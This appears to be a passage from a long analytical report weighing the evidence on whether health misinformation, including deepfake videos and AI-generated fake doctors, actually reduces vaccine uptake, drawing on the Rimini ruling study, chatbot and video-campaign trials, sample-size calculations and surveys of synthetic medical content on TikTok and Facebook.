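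De Saint Laurent and colleagues add two problems that affect regional studies in general. Researchers seldom know how much misinformation each person in an area saw. Areas where people share more of it may simply have more residents who already thought the virus harmless and would have refused public health measures anyway. The people who post misinformation may not be the ones who go unvaccinated.

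### Vaccine scares before and after social media

Sudden scares provide better evidence than long-standing differences between regions, because researchers can compare uptake before and after. The best-known scare began in 1998, when Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Van der Linden and colleagues report that British MMR uptake fell from 92% in 1995 to 80% in 2003. They accept that this is not causal evidence, but know of no other explanation for such a large drop. Part of the drop may have come before the scare, since they measure it from three years before Wakefield's paper.

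*Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* describes a three-month campaign by a local newspaper, the *South Wales Evening Post*, that questioned the MMR vaccine. Uptake fell significantly in the areas the newspaper served, compared with the local average. National news reached the whole region, so it can't easily explain why those areas did worse. This is the closest test in the literature of how print alone affects uptake. However, parents there may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, and a local scare could also have spread by word of mouth.

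Larger falls in uptake are harder to interpret. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite falls in uptake of the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, from 87% to 50% in Ireland and from 70% to 1% in Japan. Japan's government stopped actively recommending the vaccine in response to the false reports of side effects, so the fall there combines any effect of parents' beliefs with the effect of losing the official recommendation.

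### The Rimini ruling

The most carefully analysed case began in March 2012, when a judge in Rimini, Italy, awarded compensation to a family on the ground that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. *Giving Bad Science the Stamp of Approval* recounts that the court's own expert relied on Wakefield's paper, which *The Lancet* had retracted two years earlier, and that the government's lawyers did not attend the hearing. By the time a higher court overturned the decision, Italian Google searches for "vaccines autism" had risen by 600%.

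Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019), in *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, used the ruling as a quasi-experiment, in which events rather than researchers expose some people more than others. They reasoned that false claims about the ruling spread mainly online, so areas with better broadband would have been more exposed to them. Broadband coverage depended largely on old telephone lines and mountainous terrain, which have no obvious connection with parents' views on vaccines.

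Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in uptake instead of levels. Suppose that after 2012 uptake fell from 92% to 87% in a well-connected region and from 91% to 89% in a poorly connected one. Factors that affected all of Italy equally would account for a 2-point fall in both regions. The method attributes the extra 3-point fall in the first region to its greater exposure, assuming that uptake would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both.

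Carrieri and colleagues applied this to 21 Italian areas from 2006 to 2016. The table shows the additional fall in uptake after the ruling for each extra 10 percentage points of broadband coverage. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Vaccine | Further fall, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | 1.44 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| Hepatitis B | 1.55 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
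| Polio | 1.23 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus | 1.14 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* type B | 0.73 | −0.3 to 1.8 |

Before the ruling, uptake had followed similar trends in areas with more and less broadband. The researchers also repeated the analysis 2,000 times with randomly chosen dates and levels of broadband, and very rarely found effects as large as the real one. Chance is therefore fairly unlikely to explain the result.

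The ruling's role is less certain. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity*, an account of Italian vaccination policy, lists other scares in the same years. In 2014 Italian media wrongly linked a flu vaccine to the deaths of elderly people, a court in Milan blamed a different childhood vaccine for autism, and a prosecutor in Trani opened an inquiry into the supposed link. By 2015, MMR uptake had fallen by about five percentage points, to 85.2%. Better-connected areas would have been more exposed to all of these stories, so the Italian study is better evidence of the effect of several years of online vaccine scares than of a single piece of news.

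The fall in vaccination rates for other diseases is also ambiguous. Doubts about MMR may have spread to vaccines in general, or something unrelated to the ruling may have lowered all the rates. Carrieri and colleagues suggest that the rate for the last vaccine in the table did not fall significantly because that vaccine was recommended rather than compulsory, while misinformation mostly concerned compulsory vaccines. This explanation is doubtful because Italy has a combined injection that protects against that infection along with hepatitis B, polio, diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus, so parents who refuse the injection refuse protection against all six. The estimate is also too imprecise to show that the rate for this vaccine changed differently from the others.

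The larger problem for comparing formats is that nobody measured what Italian parents saw. The broadband variable counts households that could connect, whether or not they did, and those that connected could watch videos about the ruling as easily as read about it. The study therefore estimates the effect of all kinds of online misinformation, and only part of that estimate belongs in the baseline for text.

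### How large the baseline is

Experiments on vaccination intentions fit the American Psychological Association's judgement that the average effect is small. Several false posts about a new vaccine lowered intentions by 2 to 6 percentage points. The higher figure counts only people who were no longer certain they would accept the vaccine. A single invented headline about a familiar vaccine had no detectable effect. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen, Watts and Rand that a vaccine-sceptical link on Facebook lowers intentions by about 2%.

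By these figures, synthetic media would need only a modest effect to exceed that of text. The MIT experiments with genuine clips suggested that video might influence people about twice as much as text. If that held for deepfakes, five of them about a new vaccine would lower definite acceptance by about 12 points, compared with 6 for five written posts. An experiment with about 1,100 people per group would probably detect that difference. A single written post about a familiar vaccine has an effect close to zero, so a clip with twice that effect would still change very little, and detecting it would take many thousands of participants.

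None of these experiments recorded who got vaccinated, so no comparable figure exists for uptake. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has a clear causal role in reducing uptake. The experiments support a causal effect on intentions, and the South Wales and Italian comparisons make a causal effect on uptake likely, but none of this evidence shows how many missed doses a given false claim causes.

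The declines during real scares, about 5 points in Italy and up to 12 in Britain, were larger than most of the experimental effects. They also came after the claim had been repeated for years, apparently with the support of a medical journal or a court. Britain's decline was over by 2003, before Facebook, YouTube or deepfakes existed.

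## Whether changed minds become changed behaviour

A false claim reduces vaccinations only if it deters people who would otherwise have been vaccinated. Misinformation experiments almost always end with a questionnaire and don't track what people do afterwards, so most of the evidence on whether changed beliefs change behaviour comes from trials that encouraged healthy behaviour and one large study of political action.

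### From intending to turning up

In the summer of 2021, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues asked Swedes aged 18 to 49 whether they would get a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine within 30 days of becoming eligible (*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2021). The Public Health Agency of Sweden then linked their answers to the national vaccination records. Of everyone in the control group, 83.2% said they would and 71.6% did, so at least 14% of those who intended to get vaccinated did not do it in time.

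Cost can stop people who want a vaccine from getting one. Most Chinese parents have to pay for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), at $48 a dose for the domestic product and $183 for an imported one that covers more strains. Limited access can stop people too. In *Effect of Targeted Behavioral Science Messages on COVID-19 Vaccination Registration*, a trial at a large American health system, an email more than doubled the share of employees who registered for a vaccine within three days, but many of them then found no appointments available.

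People also forget or put things off. For *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021) worked with UCLA Health to text eligible patients a reminder with a booking link. Without a reminder, 13.9% got their first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks, and the reminder added 3.6 percentage points. Counting doses from any provider, the gain was 2.1 points, because some of these patients would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A simple reminder could hardly have had this effect unless some patients were already willing but had not got round to booking.

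The last reason is that people who have just read a leaflet in favour of a vaccine can guess which questionnaire answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it out of politeness. The same can happen after people read a false post against a vaccine, and de Saint Laurent and colleagues suspected that it did in the experiment by Loomba and colleagues. A vaccination register avoids this problem because it records whether people were vaccinated.

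Intentions are still informative, since *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* reports that they correlated strongly with later uptake. But a message that raises intentions may not raise uptake by as much. Writing down arguments that would convince someone else to get vaccinated raised some of the Swedish participants' own intentions by 2.7 points and their uptake by 1.3 points, but only the rise in intentions was statistically significant. Across all three exercises of this kind, intention rose by 1.8 points and uptake by 1.2, with a 95% interval for uptake of roughly −1 to +3.5, so the whole rise in intention may have carried over, or none of it. A payment of 200 kronor, about $24, raised intention by 3.7 points and uptake by 4.2.

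These obstacles make it harder to encourage vaccination than to discourage it. Someone persuaded by a leaflet still has to book, travel and perhaps pay, while someone put off by the Tam video only has to do nothing. But some of the people the video puts off would never have gone anyway. If the Swedish rate of follow-through applied, talking 6 people in 100 out of their intention to get vaccinated would mean about 5 fewer doses. The loss would probably be smaller, because people who are easily talked out of a vaccine may also be the ones who would have forgotten the appointment.

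A questionnaire can also miss harm. A mother who vaguely remembers a claim about blood clots may still say she intends to vaccinate her child, and then put off booking the appointment for a year.

### Petitions and the limits of attitudes

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether persuasion changes behaviour. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults had written conversations with AI models, lasting about seven minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The control group discussed a neutral topic with a model. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

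The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the versions that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. They correlated the effects on attitudes with the effects on signing, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three kinds of conversation) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was statistically significant.

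Correlations across so few versions are very uncertain. The 95% interval is about −0.5 to +0.5 for the first and −0.6 to +0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

Comparing the instructions given to the models provides more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, models told to pack the conversation with information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions. Yet both groups of models raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

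Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that changing minds and mobilising people are different tasks. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it and needed prompting more than persuasion.

Beliefs may still influence what a person does. The correlations compare versions of a conversation, not individuals, so a participant whose mind changed may well have been more likely to sign. But the finding suggests that the format that changes beliefs most may not change behaviour most. Lee and Hameleers found stronger misperceptions after a deepfake about cold water than after the same claim in text. Even if a larger study confirmed that, the deepfake might change no more people's drinking habits than the text did. Conversely, a video that convinces people no better than text might still be better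 at getting them to act.

Vaccination may not follow the same pattern as petitions. Signing a petition was free, took a minute and came straight after the conversation, and participants were being paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they studied as relatively low-cost and leave vaccination and dieting to future research.

If false health videos also work mainly by mobilising people who already agree, they would do less damage to vaccine uptake, because convinced opponents were not planning to be vaccinated. Sales of fake cures would be a greater concern. The Tam video promotes a product to viewers who already fear clots, and a purchase, like a signature, takes only a few clicks.

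### Two chatbots and the HPV vaccine

Two trials have tested whether an AI chatbot can persuade parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, and their headline results seem to conflict. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, reported a large improvement in behaviour. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, reported an improvement in intentions but not in uptake.

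| | Hou and colleagues | Sehgal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place and year | Shanghai and Anhui, China, 2024 | United States, Canada and Britain, 2025 |
| Parents | 2,671, recruited through schools | 1,297, recruited online |
| Chatbot | Two weeks of access | One conversation of at least three minutes |
| Comparison | Usual local promotion | No message, or government text for at least three minutes |
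| Intention | No significant difference in the change | Higher at first; no chatbot effect by 45 days |
| Behaviour | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% | No gain in reported vaccination at 15 or 45 days |

The Chinese result depends on what counts as uptake. Of the 92 parents in the chatbot group who met the trial's goal, 75 had only made an appointment. Seventeen daughters (1.3%) had received the vaccine, compared with one (0.1%) in the usual-care group. Two weeks is a short time to get an appointment, and many of the bookings probably led to a dose, but the trial ended before anyone could count them. The parents also reported the outcomes themselves.

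In China, willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. But 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others, a difference that measuring only intentions would have missed. This looks like the mobilisation that Hackenburg and colleagues describe, since most of these parents were already willing and the chatbot seems to have prompted some of them to act.

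The parents in the other trial were much more reluctant. Before the experiment they put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). The government text raised that figure by 13.5 points compared with no message, a standardised effect of 0.53. The two versions of the chatbot had standardised effects of 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days only the text still had an effect, of 5.9 points. The effects may have faded because the arguments wore off, or because parents had at first answered partly out of politeness. The researchers had tried to limit politeness by asking about intentions at least a week before the chatbot conversation, so that parents would be less aware that anyone was measuring a change.

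The lack of a clear gain in vaccination is only weak evidence that the chatbots had no effect, because the estimates are imprecise. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with 930 parents, reports that vaccination at 45 days was 3 points higher with one chatbot than with no message, 1 point higher with the other and 2 points higher with the government text. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 95% interval for the first chatbot runs from about −1 to +7. That interval includes zero, but it also includes the 1.2-point gain in doses in China and the 5.3-point gain in doses and bookings together, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

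The two trials also used different comparisons. The Chinese parents in the control group received no extra material, so a leaflet might have done as much as the chatbot. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) quotes the American team on obstacles that no message removes, including time, money and access to a paediatrician. A third trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, enrolled 7,368 Americans and again found that a chatbot and a brochure raised intentions by similar amounts. It did not measure uptake, and could not have done so for every participant because some had no children yet.

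All of these messages were written and accurate. The trials show that text can change intentions considerably more than most of the misinformation experiments did, and that even then researchers cannot infer the effect on uptake from the effect on intentions.

### Real videos and recorded behaviour

The best evidence on video comes from public health campaigns that researchers ran as experiments. They randomly chose which areas would see the videos as online adverts, then compared how people behaved there and elsewhere.

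*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a 27-second advert that the researchers made from Fox News interviews in which Donald Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine. In October 2021 they spent nearly $100,000 to show it on YouTube to about 6 million people in areas with low vaccine uptake. They estimated that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received it, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at a cost of about $1 per extra vaccination.

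The total is large, but the estimate behind it is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. The researchers reported a p value of .097 from a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a decrease, would give about .19. When they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the effect shrank and was not significant even by their looser standard.

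The researchers expected Trump's endorsement in the advert to carry extra weight with his supporters because he was an unlikely source, having done little to publicise his support for the vaccine since leaving office. The Tam video uses the same device in reverse, with a vaccine advocate who appears to warn against vaccines. But it is not well established that unlikely sources are more persuasive. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a survey experiment with unvaccinated Americans, found only mixed evidence that Trump was an especially effective messenger for conservatives.

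Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) found a clearer effect in their trial, *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*. Doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos on their phones, asking people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. Facebook showed the videos to nearly 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas. The researchers then measured travel using location data from Facebook users' phones rather than self-reports.

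In counties where more areas got the videos, people travelled about 1 percentage point less in the three days before each holiday, measured against their travel in February 2020 (95% interval 0.4 to 1.6). Recorded COVID-19 infections over the following weeks were 3.5% lower in the areas that got the videos (0.7% to 6.2%). The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change. The size of the drop in infections is a little surprising given the small change in travel, though long journeys that bring separate households together may spread more disease than local outings.

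Much of the same team then tried to raise vaccination in the United States and France. In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, Ho, Breza and colleagues describe half-minute videos in which doctors and nurses answered common doubts. The videos reached 17.8 million Facebook users in the United States and 11.5 million in France in the winter of 2021–22. Vaccinations did not detectably increase in either country, and the data rule out a gain in first doses of more than about 0.16 percentage points in the American areas and 0.02 points in the French ones.

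The narrow interval makes this much stronger evidence of a negligible effect than the HPV chatbot result. But the estimate covers everyone in an area, including people who didn't watch. In the United States, only 3 to 5% of plays reached the halfway mark. If Facebook had served a video to every adult in a county and 4% had watched half of it, a 3-point effect on those viewers would have raised the county's rate by only 0.12 points, an increase too small for the trial to rule out.

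Timing probably matters too. By then the vaccine had been available for months, and Ho and colleagues suggest that few persuadable people were left. The previous summer, France had already introduced strong incentives to get vaccinated. By the same reasoning, a deepfake that falsely warns against a vaccine could prevent few doses if most people have already had the vaccine or firmly refused it.

The results for travel and vaccination may also differ because refraining from something takes less effort than doing it, such as making an appointment to get vaccinated. The holiday videos discouraged people from travelling, much as a fake video warning against a vaccine discourages them from getting it. If so, the travel trial is the better guide to what a vaccine scare on video could do, but the two campaigns differ in too many ways to establish this.

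All three campaigns used genuine video, so they show roughly what a perfect deepfake could achieve in an advert. They cannot show that it would achieve more than text, because none of them tested the same message as text in another group of areas. Some other trials only appear to make this comparison. In *The Efficacy of a Brief, Altruism-Eliciting Video Intervention*, one group watched a video that encouraged vaccination, while the other read a text about other ways to stay healthy.

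The reminder trial by Dai and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Half the patients who got a text reminder also got a link to a two-minute video about COVID-19 and the vaccine. The video had raised intentions to get vaccinated in a separate online study, but in the field it didn't detectably increase vaccination beyond the reminder alone. Only 21% of people chose to watch it. With about 37,000 patients in each group, the trial could estimate the difference to within about half a percentage point either way. If the video had raised vaccination by 3 points among those who watched, the overall increase would have been about 0.6 points, which the trial could easily have missed. The video also contained information that the reminder lacked, so the trial tested adding a video to the text rather than replacing the text with a video.

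### How many people a trial would need

A realistic effect on uptake to look for is about one percentage point. In *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues pooled 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram campaigns from 174 public health organisations. On average, the campaigns shifted self-reported beliefs by close to 1%, and effects on behaviour could well be smaller.

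Suppose that 50% of people get vaccinated after reading the clot claim and 49% after watching it as a deepfake. The number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of uptake. The first part, the same as in the calculation for the cold-water experiment, comes to 7.84. The part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.2499, and the difference squared is 0.0001. The result is about 39,000 people per group, or 78,000 in all.

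Because the formula squares the difference, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| Fall in uptake | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | about 1,600 |
| 50% to 49% | about 39,000 |
| 50% to 49.5% | about 157,000 |

These figures assume that everyone watches or reads the message. If only one person in five did, as with the UCLA video, a 1-point effect on them would average 0.2 points across the group, and the trial would need nearly a million people per group.

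Deepfake experiments are much smaller than this. Lee and Hameleers had about 104 people per group. If they had been able to check a vaccination register, they could have reliably detected only a fall in uptake of at least around 19 percentage points, which is more than the whole British decline during the MMR scare. They would therefore have learned almost nothing from a non-significant result.

Nobody has measured whether deepfakes change health behaviour. Ching and colleagues found no deepfake study that recorded uptake, so deepfakes could be harmless, as damaging as text misinformation, or far more damaging. Even a small effect would matter. If a health service invites 10 million people for vaccination, a fall of one percentage point in uptake means 100,000 fewer people vaccinated, and a laboratory study would not detect a fall that small.

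The lack of evidence doesn't support the fear that synthetic media changes health behaviour more than text does, either. Campaigns with real videos are a rough guide, and they suggest that a short clip in a feed changes behaviour by about one percentage point at best, and often by no detectable amount. Repeated exposure might do more, but none of these trials followed people through months of it.

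### Why the direct trial is off limits

A trial with a harmful fake could find an effect on behaviour only if it harmed some participants. If the deepfake lowered uptake from 50% to 49%, about 390 of the 39,000 people who watched it would go unvaccinated because of the format. The claim itself might also put off people in both groups. Some of those who went unvaccinated might catch the disease or pass it on to people outside the study.

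Informed consent cannot fix this, because participants can agree to the risk only if they know the video is fake, and knowing that removes the situation the trial is meant to test. Uptake takes weeks to record, so a prompt correction would spoil the measurement, while a delayed one would leave people with a false belief during the weeks when it could do harm. Participants might also copy the video and post it, and viewers would not receive the correction.

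Researchers have been cautious even with accurate messages. Before the Christmas campaign, Breza and colleagues dropped 60 rural counties that had voted heavily for Trump, because hostile comments at Thanksgiving made them worry that the doctors' videos might backfire. If true advice calls for this much care, an ethics committee seems very unlikely to approve a false warning about vaccines.

The safest alternative is to test the format with true advice. A health system could send one group of patients a written message from a doctor, a second group a video of the doctor saying the same words, and a third a synthetic version made with the doctor's permission, then look up who got vaccinated. Such a trial could enrol enough people, since the first reminder trial at UCLA Health alone included 93,354. It would show whether video changes behaviour more than text, and whether a synthetic speaker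 works as well as a real one. The results might not hold for a false warning.

Studies that already show people a false claim and correct it within minutes could also record a small act before the correction, such as whether people click a link to book an appointment. This would add no risk to anyone. In the Swedish trial, clicks were better than stated intentions at distinguishing interventions that changed behaviour from those that changed only what people said. The payment raised clicks by 4.9 percentage points and uptake by about as much, while the writing exercises and the quiz raised neither significantly. However, people who click may not get vaccinated, and clicks can't capture a doubt that surfaces a month later.

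## How many people see health fakes and what that implies

Researchers who compare false video with false text decide in advance how many people will see each. Online, the same claim can reach audiences of very different sizes depending on its format. Whether a video does more harm than a written post therefore depends on how many people see each, as well as on how persuasive each is.

### Extra persuasion and extra reach

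The total effect of a false claim is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each of them. For vaccination, the effect per person can be the fall in the chance of getting vaccinated, which makes the total the number of missed vaccinations. Let *R*ₜ be the number of people who read the claim as text and *e*ₜ its average effect on them, and let *R*ᵥ and *e*ᵥ be the same quantities for video. The extra harm from video is

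*R*ᵥ × *e*ᵥ − *R*ₜ × *e*ₜ = *R*ₜ × (*e*ᵥ − *e*ₜ) + (*R*ᵥ − *R*ₜ) × *e*ᵥ

The term *R*ₜ × (*e*ᵥ − *e*ₜ) is extra persuasion, the additional harm that video would do if it reached only as many people as the text. The term (*R*ᵥ − *R*ₜ) × *e*ᵥ is extra reach, the harm that video does because its audience is larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 people read the clot claim and 500,000 watch it as a deepfake. If the text stops 0.5% of its readers from getting vaccinated and the deepfake stops 0.6% of its viewers, the text causes 1,000 missed vaccinations and the deepfake 3,000. Of the 2,000 extra, 200 come from the deepfake being more persuasive (200,000 × 0.1%) and 1,800 from its larger audience (300,000 × 0.6%). A laboratory experiment could measure only the difference between 0.5% and 0.6%, not the difference in audience size that accounts for nine-tenths of the extra missed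 vaccinations.

The deepfake's 300,000 additional viewers are also more persuaded than readers would have been, which accounts for 300 of the missed vaccinations. The formula counts those 300 under reach, but they could equally go under persuasion. Reach matters more in this example either way. If the deepfake had reached only 150,000 people, it would have caused 900 missed vaccinations, fewer than the text, despite being more persuasive.

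The average effect also depends on who sees the fake. A video that Facebook shows mainly to people already firmly against vaccination may reach an enormous audience and change almost nothing, while an advert shown to a few thousand people with diabetes may do a lot of harm. A video and a post that make the same claim may therefore have different effects partly because different people see them.

### Headlines on Facebook in early 2021

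*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated the reach and effect of 13,206 links about vaccines. Americans saw these links on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when COVID-19 vaccination was starting.

The researchers began with experiments with 18,725 participants in total. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that they showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be misinformation, and tested how each affected intentions to get vaccinated. Other people rated the same headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. According to CIDRAP's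 *Study*, this held whether or not the headline was true. Headlines with false claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points.

De Saint Laurent and colleagues found no change after a single invented headline, but their study could not have detected an effect this small, so the two results are compatible.

Next, the researchers used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links. They multiplied each prediction by the number of times Facebook users had seen the link, added up the results, and divided the total by Facebook's roughly 233 million American users.

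The links had 2.7 billion views, or about 12 per user. Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation had 8.7 million views, about one for every 27 users. Seeing a flagged link lowered people's intention to get vaccinated more than seeing an unflagged link that cast doubt on the vaccine. But the researchers estimated that flagged links reduced the average user's intention by just 0.05 percentage points, while these unflagged links reduced it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

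The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the CDC was investigating the cause. The headline had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that nobody yet knew the cause of death, but MIT Sloan notes that most social media users probably never read past a headline.

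### Which steps rest on a model

The view counts come from Facebook's records and the effects of the 130 headlines from experiments. The effects of the other links are predictions.

The totals also assume that a headline has the same effect in a feed as in a survey. The true effects are probably smaller, because survey participants have little else to look at, while someone scrolling through Facebook may barely notice the headline. Adding up views could exaggerate the total further, because the tenth alarming headline a person sees may change little but counts as much as the first.

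The ratio of 46 is more reliable than the totals. If all headlines have half as much effect in a feed as in a survey, both totals halve and the ratio stays the same. Repetition could lower the ratio, because people saw many more of the unflagged links, and if each additional link has less effect, the unflagged total would shrink more. Even so, the flagged links would have done as much harm only if the estimated effect of the unflagged links were dozens of times too high.

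As many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical links. This is the figure most likely to make headlines, but it is also the least certain, and Jennifer Allen calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate in Scheffler (2024). A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million people would mean about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so the researchers presumably allowed for intentions that would not have led to a dose.

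The comparison between flagged and unflagged links also doesn't cleanly separate false claims from true ones, because fact-checkers do not see everything. Websites with low credibility ratings got 5.1% of all views, while flagged links got 0.3%. Facebook's moderation may also have limited the spread of flagged links, so similar claims could reach many more people on a platform that moderates less.

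The study covered only links and does not compare video with text. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* points out that the study left out videos, photographs and written posts that users put directly on Facebook. The researchers acknowledge that the total for all content could therefore be higher, but these data don't show how much video would add.

When comparing deepfakes with text, reach can matter far more than persuasiveness. If the MIT experiments with genuine clips are a guide, a video might influence each person about twice as much as text. A written claim would then do more harm than a video if it reached more than twice as many people, and differences in audience are often much larger than that. A true but misleading headline in a respected newspaper might therefore put more people off a vaccine than a deepfake of Theresa Tam.

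### Impersonated doctors, invented doctors and synthetic voices

*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2026, classifies AI-made medical deception. A classification is needed because people use "deepfake doctor" for videos that use doctors' authority in quite different ways. For comparisons with text, the most important distinction is whether the doctor is a real person.

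Some videos impersonate a real doctor. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) traced a series of them to footage of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of child health whose likeness was used to sell menopause supplements. Someone had altered his talk at a public health conference so that he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", supposedly menopausal women's habit of putting one leg outside the blanket when they are hot. The TikTok account that posted the videos also had eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England.

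Taylor-Robinson is a respected academic, but few people would recognise him, and he is not an expert on menopause. Most viewers were probably responding to his title and the conference setting, much as they would to an invented doctor. Viewers who know the person can also be fooled. According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, the head of the American Medical Association said a doctor's mother had believed a fake video of her daughter.

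Other videos show doctors who don't exist. People's Daily's *“AI假医生”带货，这病得治* (2026), a commentary from October, describes a shift towards them in China. Earlier fakes impersonated well-known doctors, using Zhang Wenhong to sell protein bars and Zhang Boli to sell skin whitener. Now sellers generate fictional doctors instead. In one video, a figure in a white coat points to medicines on a shelf and promises a permanent cure for blocked blood vessels. People's Daily argues that inventing doctors makes fakes easier to produce, more numerous and harder to recognise. An invented doctor also has no colleagues or patients who might notice the fake and report it.

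Maldita.es investigated 232 Facebook accounts and found that 36.2% published videos of AI-generated characters posing as doctors. Some of the others posed as grandparents or healers. Of 29 Spanish-language accounts whose avatars looked like doctors, all published misinformation about illness and 41% published unsupported claims about cancer. The accounts sent people to other websites to buy books and supplements, including one on Amazon for €29.59.

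Finally, a video can use a synthetic voice to read out health advice without claiming to feature any particular doctor. AI may have contributed only the voice, and the advice may be accurate. Such a video has no false identity to make it convincing, so we can learn little about it from the experiments with fake experts.

A single account can mix these forms. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* identified 18 TikTok accounts within a few hours, starting from a search for "doctor advice". Several impersonated real doctors, including two orthopaedic surgeons who host a podcast, and another showed an unnamed man in surgical scrubs. Detection software indicated that AI had probably generated the speech in the videos. Indicator's *AI avatars* lists a similar investigation from January 2026, which found more than two dozen accounts with synthetic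 medical professionals and millions of views.

These investigations show that fake doctors are easy to find, but not how common they are, because the investigators searched for them and did not count the other health content they saw.

### How much health advice on TikTok is synthetic

Hallam, a British marketing agency, tried to count AI-generated TikTok videos in *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*. It opened a new TikTok account so that viewing history would not influence the results, then collected 1,198 of the top videos for 25 search terms about health, money, education, careers and public information. Reviewers checked them for signs of AI, such as a synthetic voice, odd visual details, repetitive scripts or AI-generated music.

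They found such signs in 235 videos, or 19.6%. Health had the highest share, at 40%.

| Search term | Top videos with signs of AI |
|---|---|
| Health tips | 84% |
| Fitness | 44% |
| Doctor advice | 28% |
| Nutrition tips | 24% |
| Mental health tips | 18% |

The 40% is the average of these five terms. Without "health tips", the average is 28.5%. For someone worried about fake doctors, the 28% for "doctor advice" is probably the most relevant figure, although it too includes videos that AI only helped to make.

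The Next Web reports that TikTok rejected the findings as coming "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and "not an accurate reflection of our platform". Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and Hallam's report includes advice to brands on how to use TikTok. Hallam's method is a better reason to be cautious about the findings.

Reviewers who judge videos by eye will sometimes mistake real ones for synthetic. Volunteers in the study by Shykula and colleagues made this mistake with 24% of real clips. At that rate, reviewers would find signs of AI in about 12 of 50 genuine videos, as many as Hallam found for "nutrition tips". Hallam's reviewers probably did better, since the volunteers saw only five seconds of silent footage. They could also have missed convincing fakes, which would make the true share higher. But false alarms could hardly explain the result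 for "health tips", where 42 of the first 50 videos showed signs of AI.

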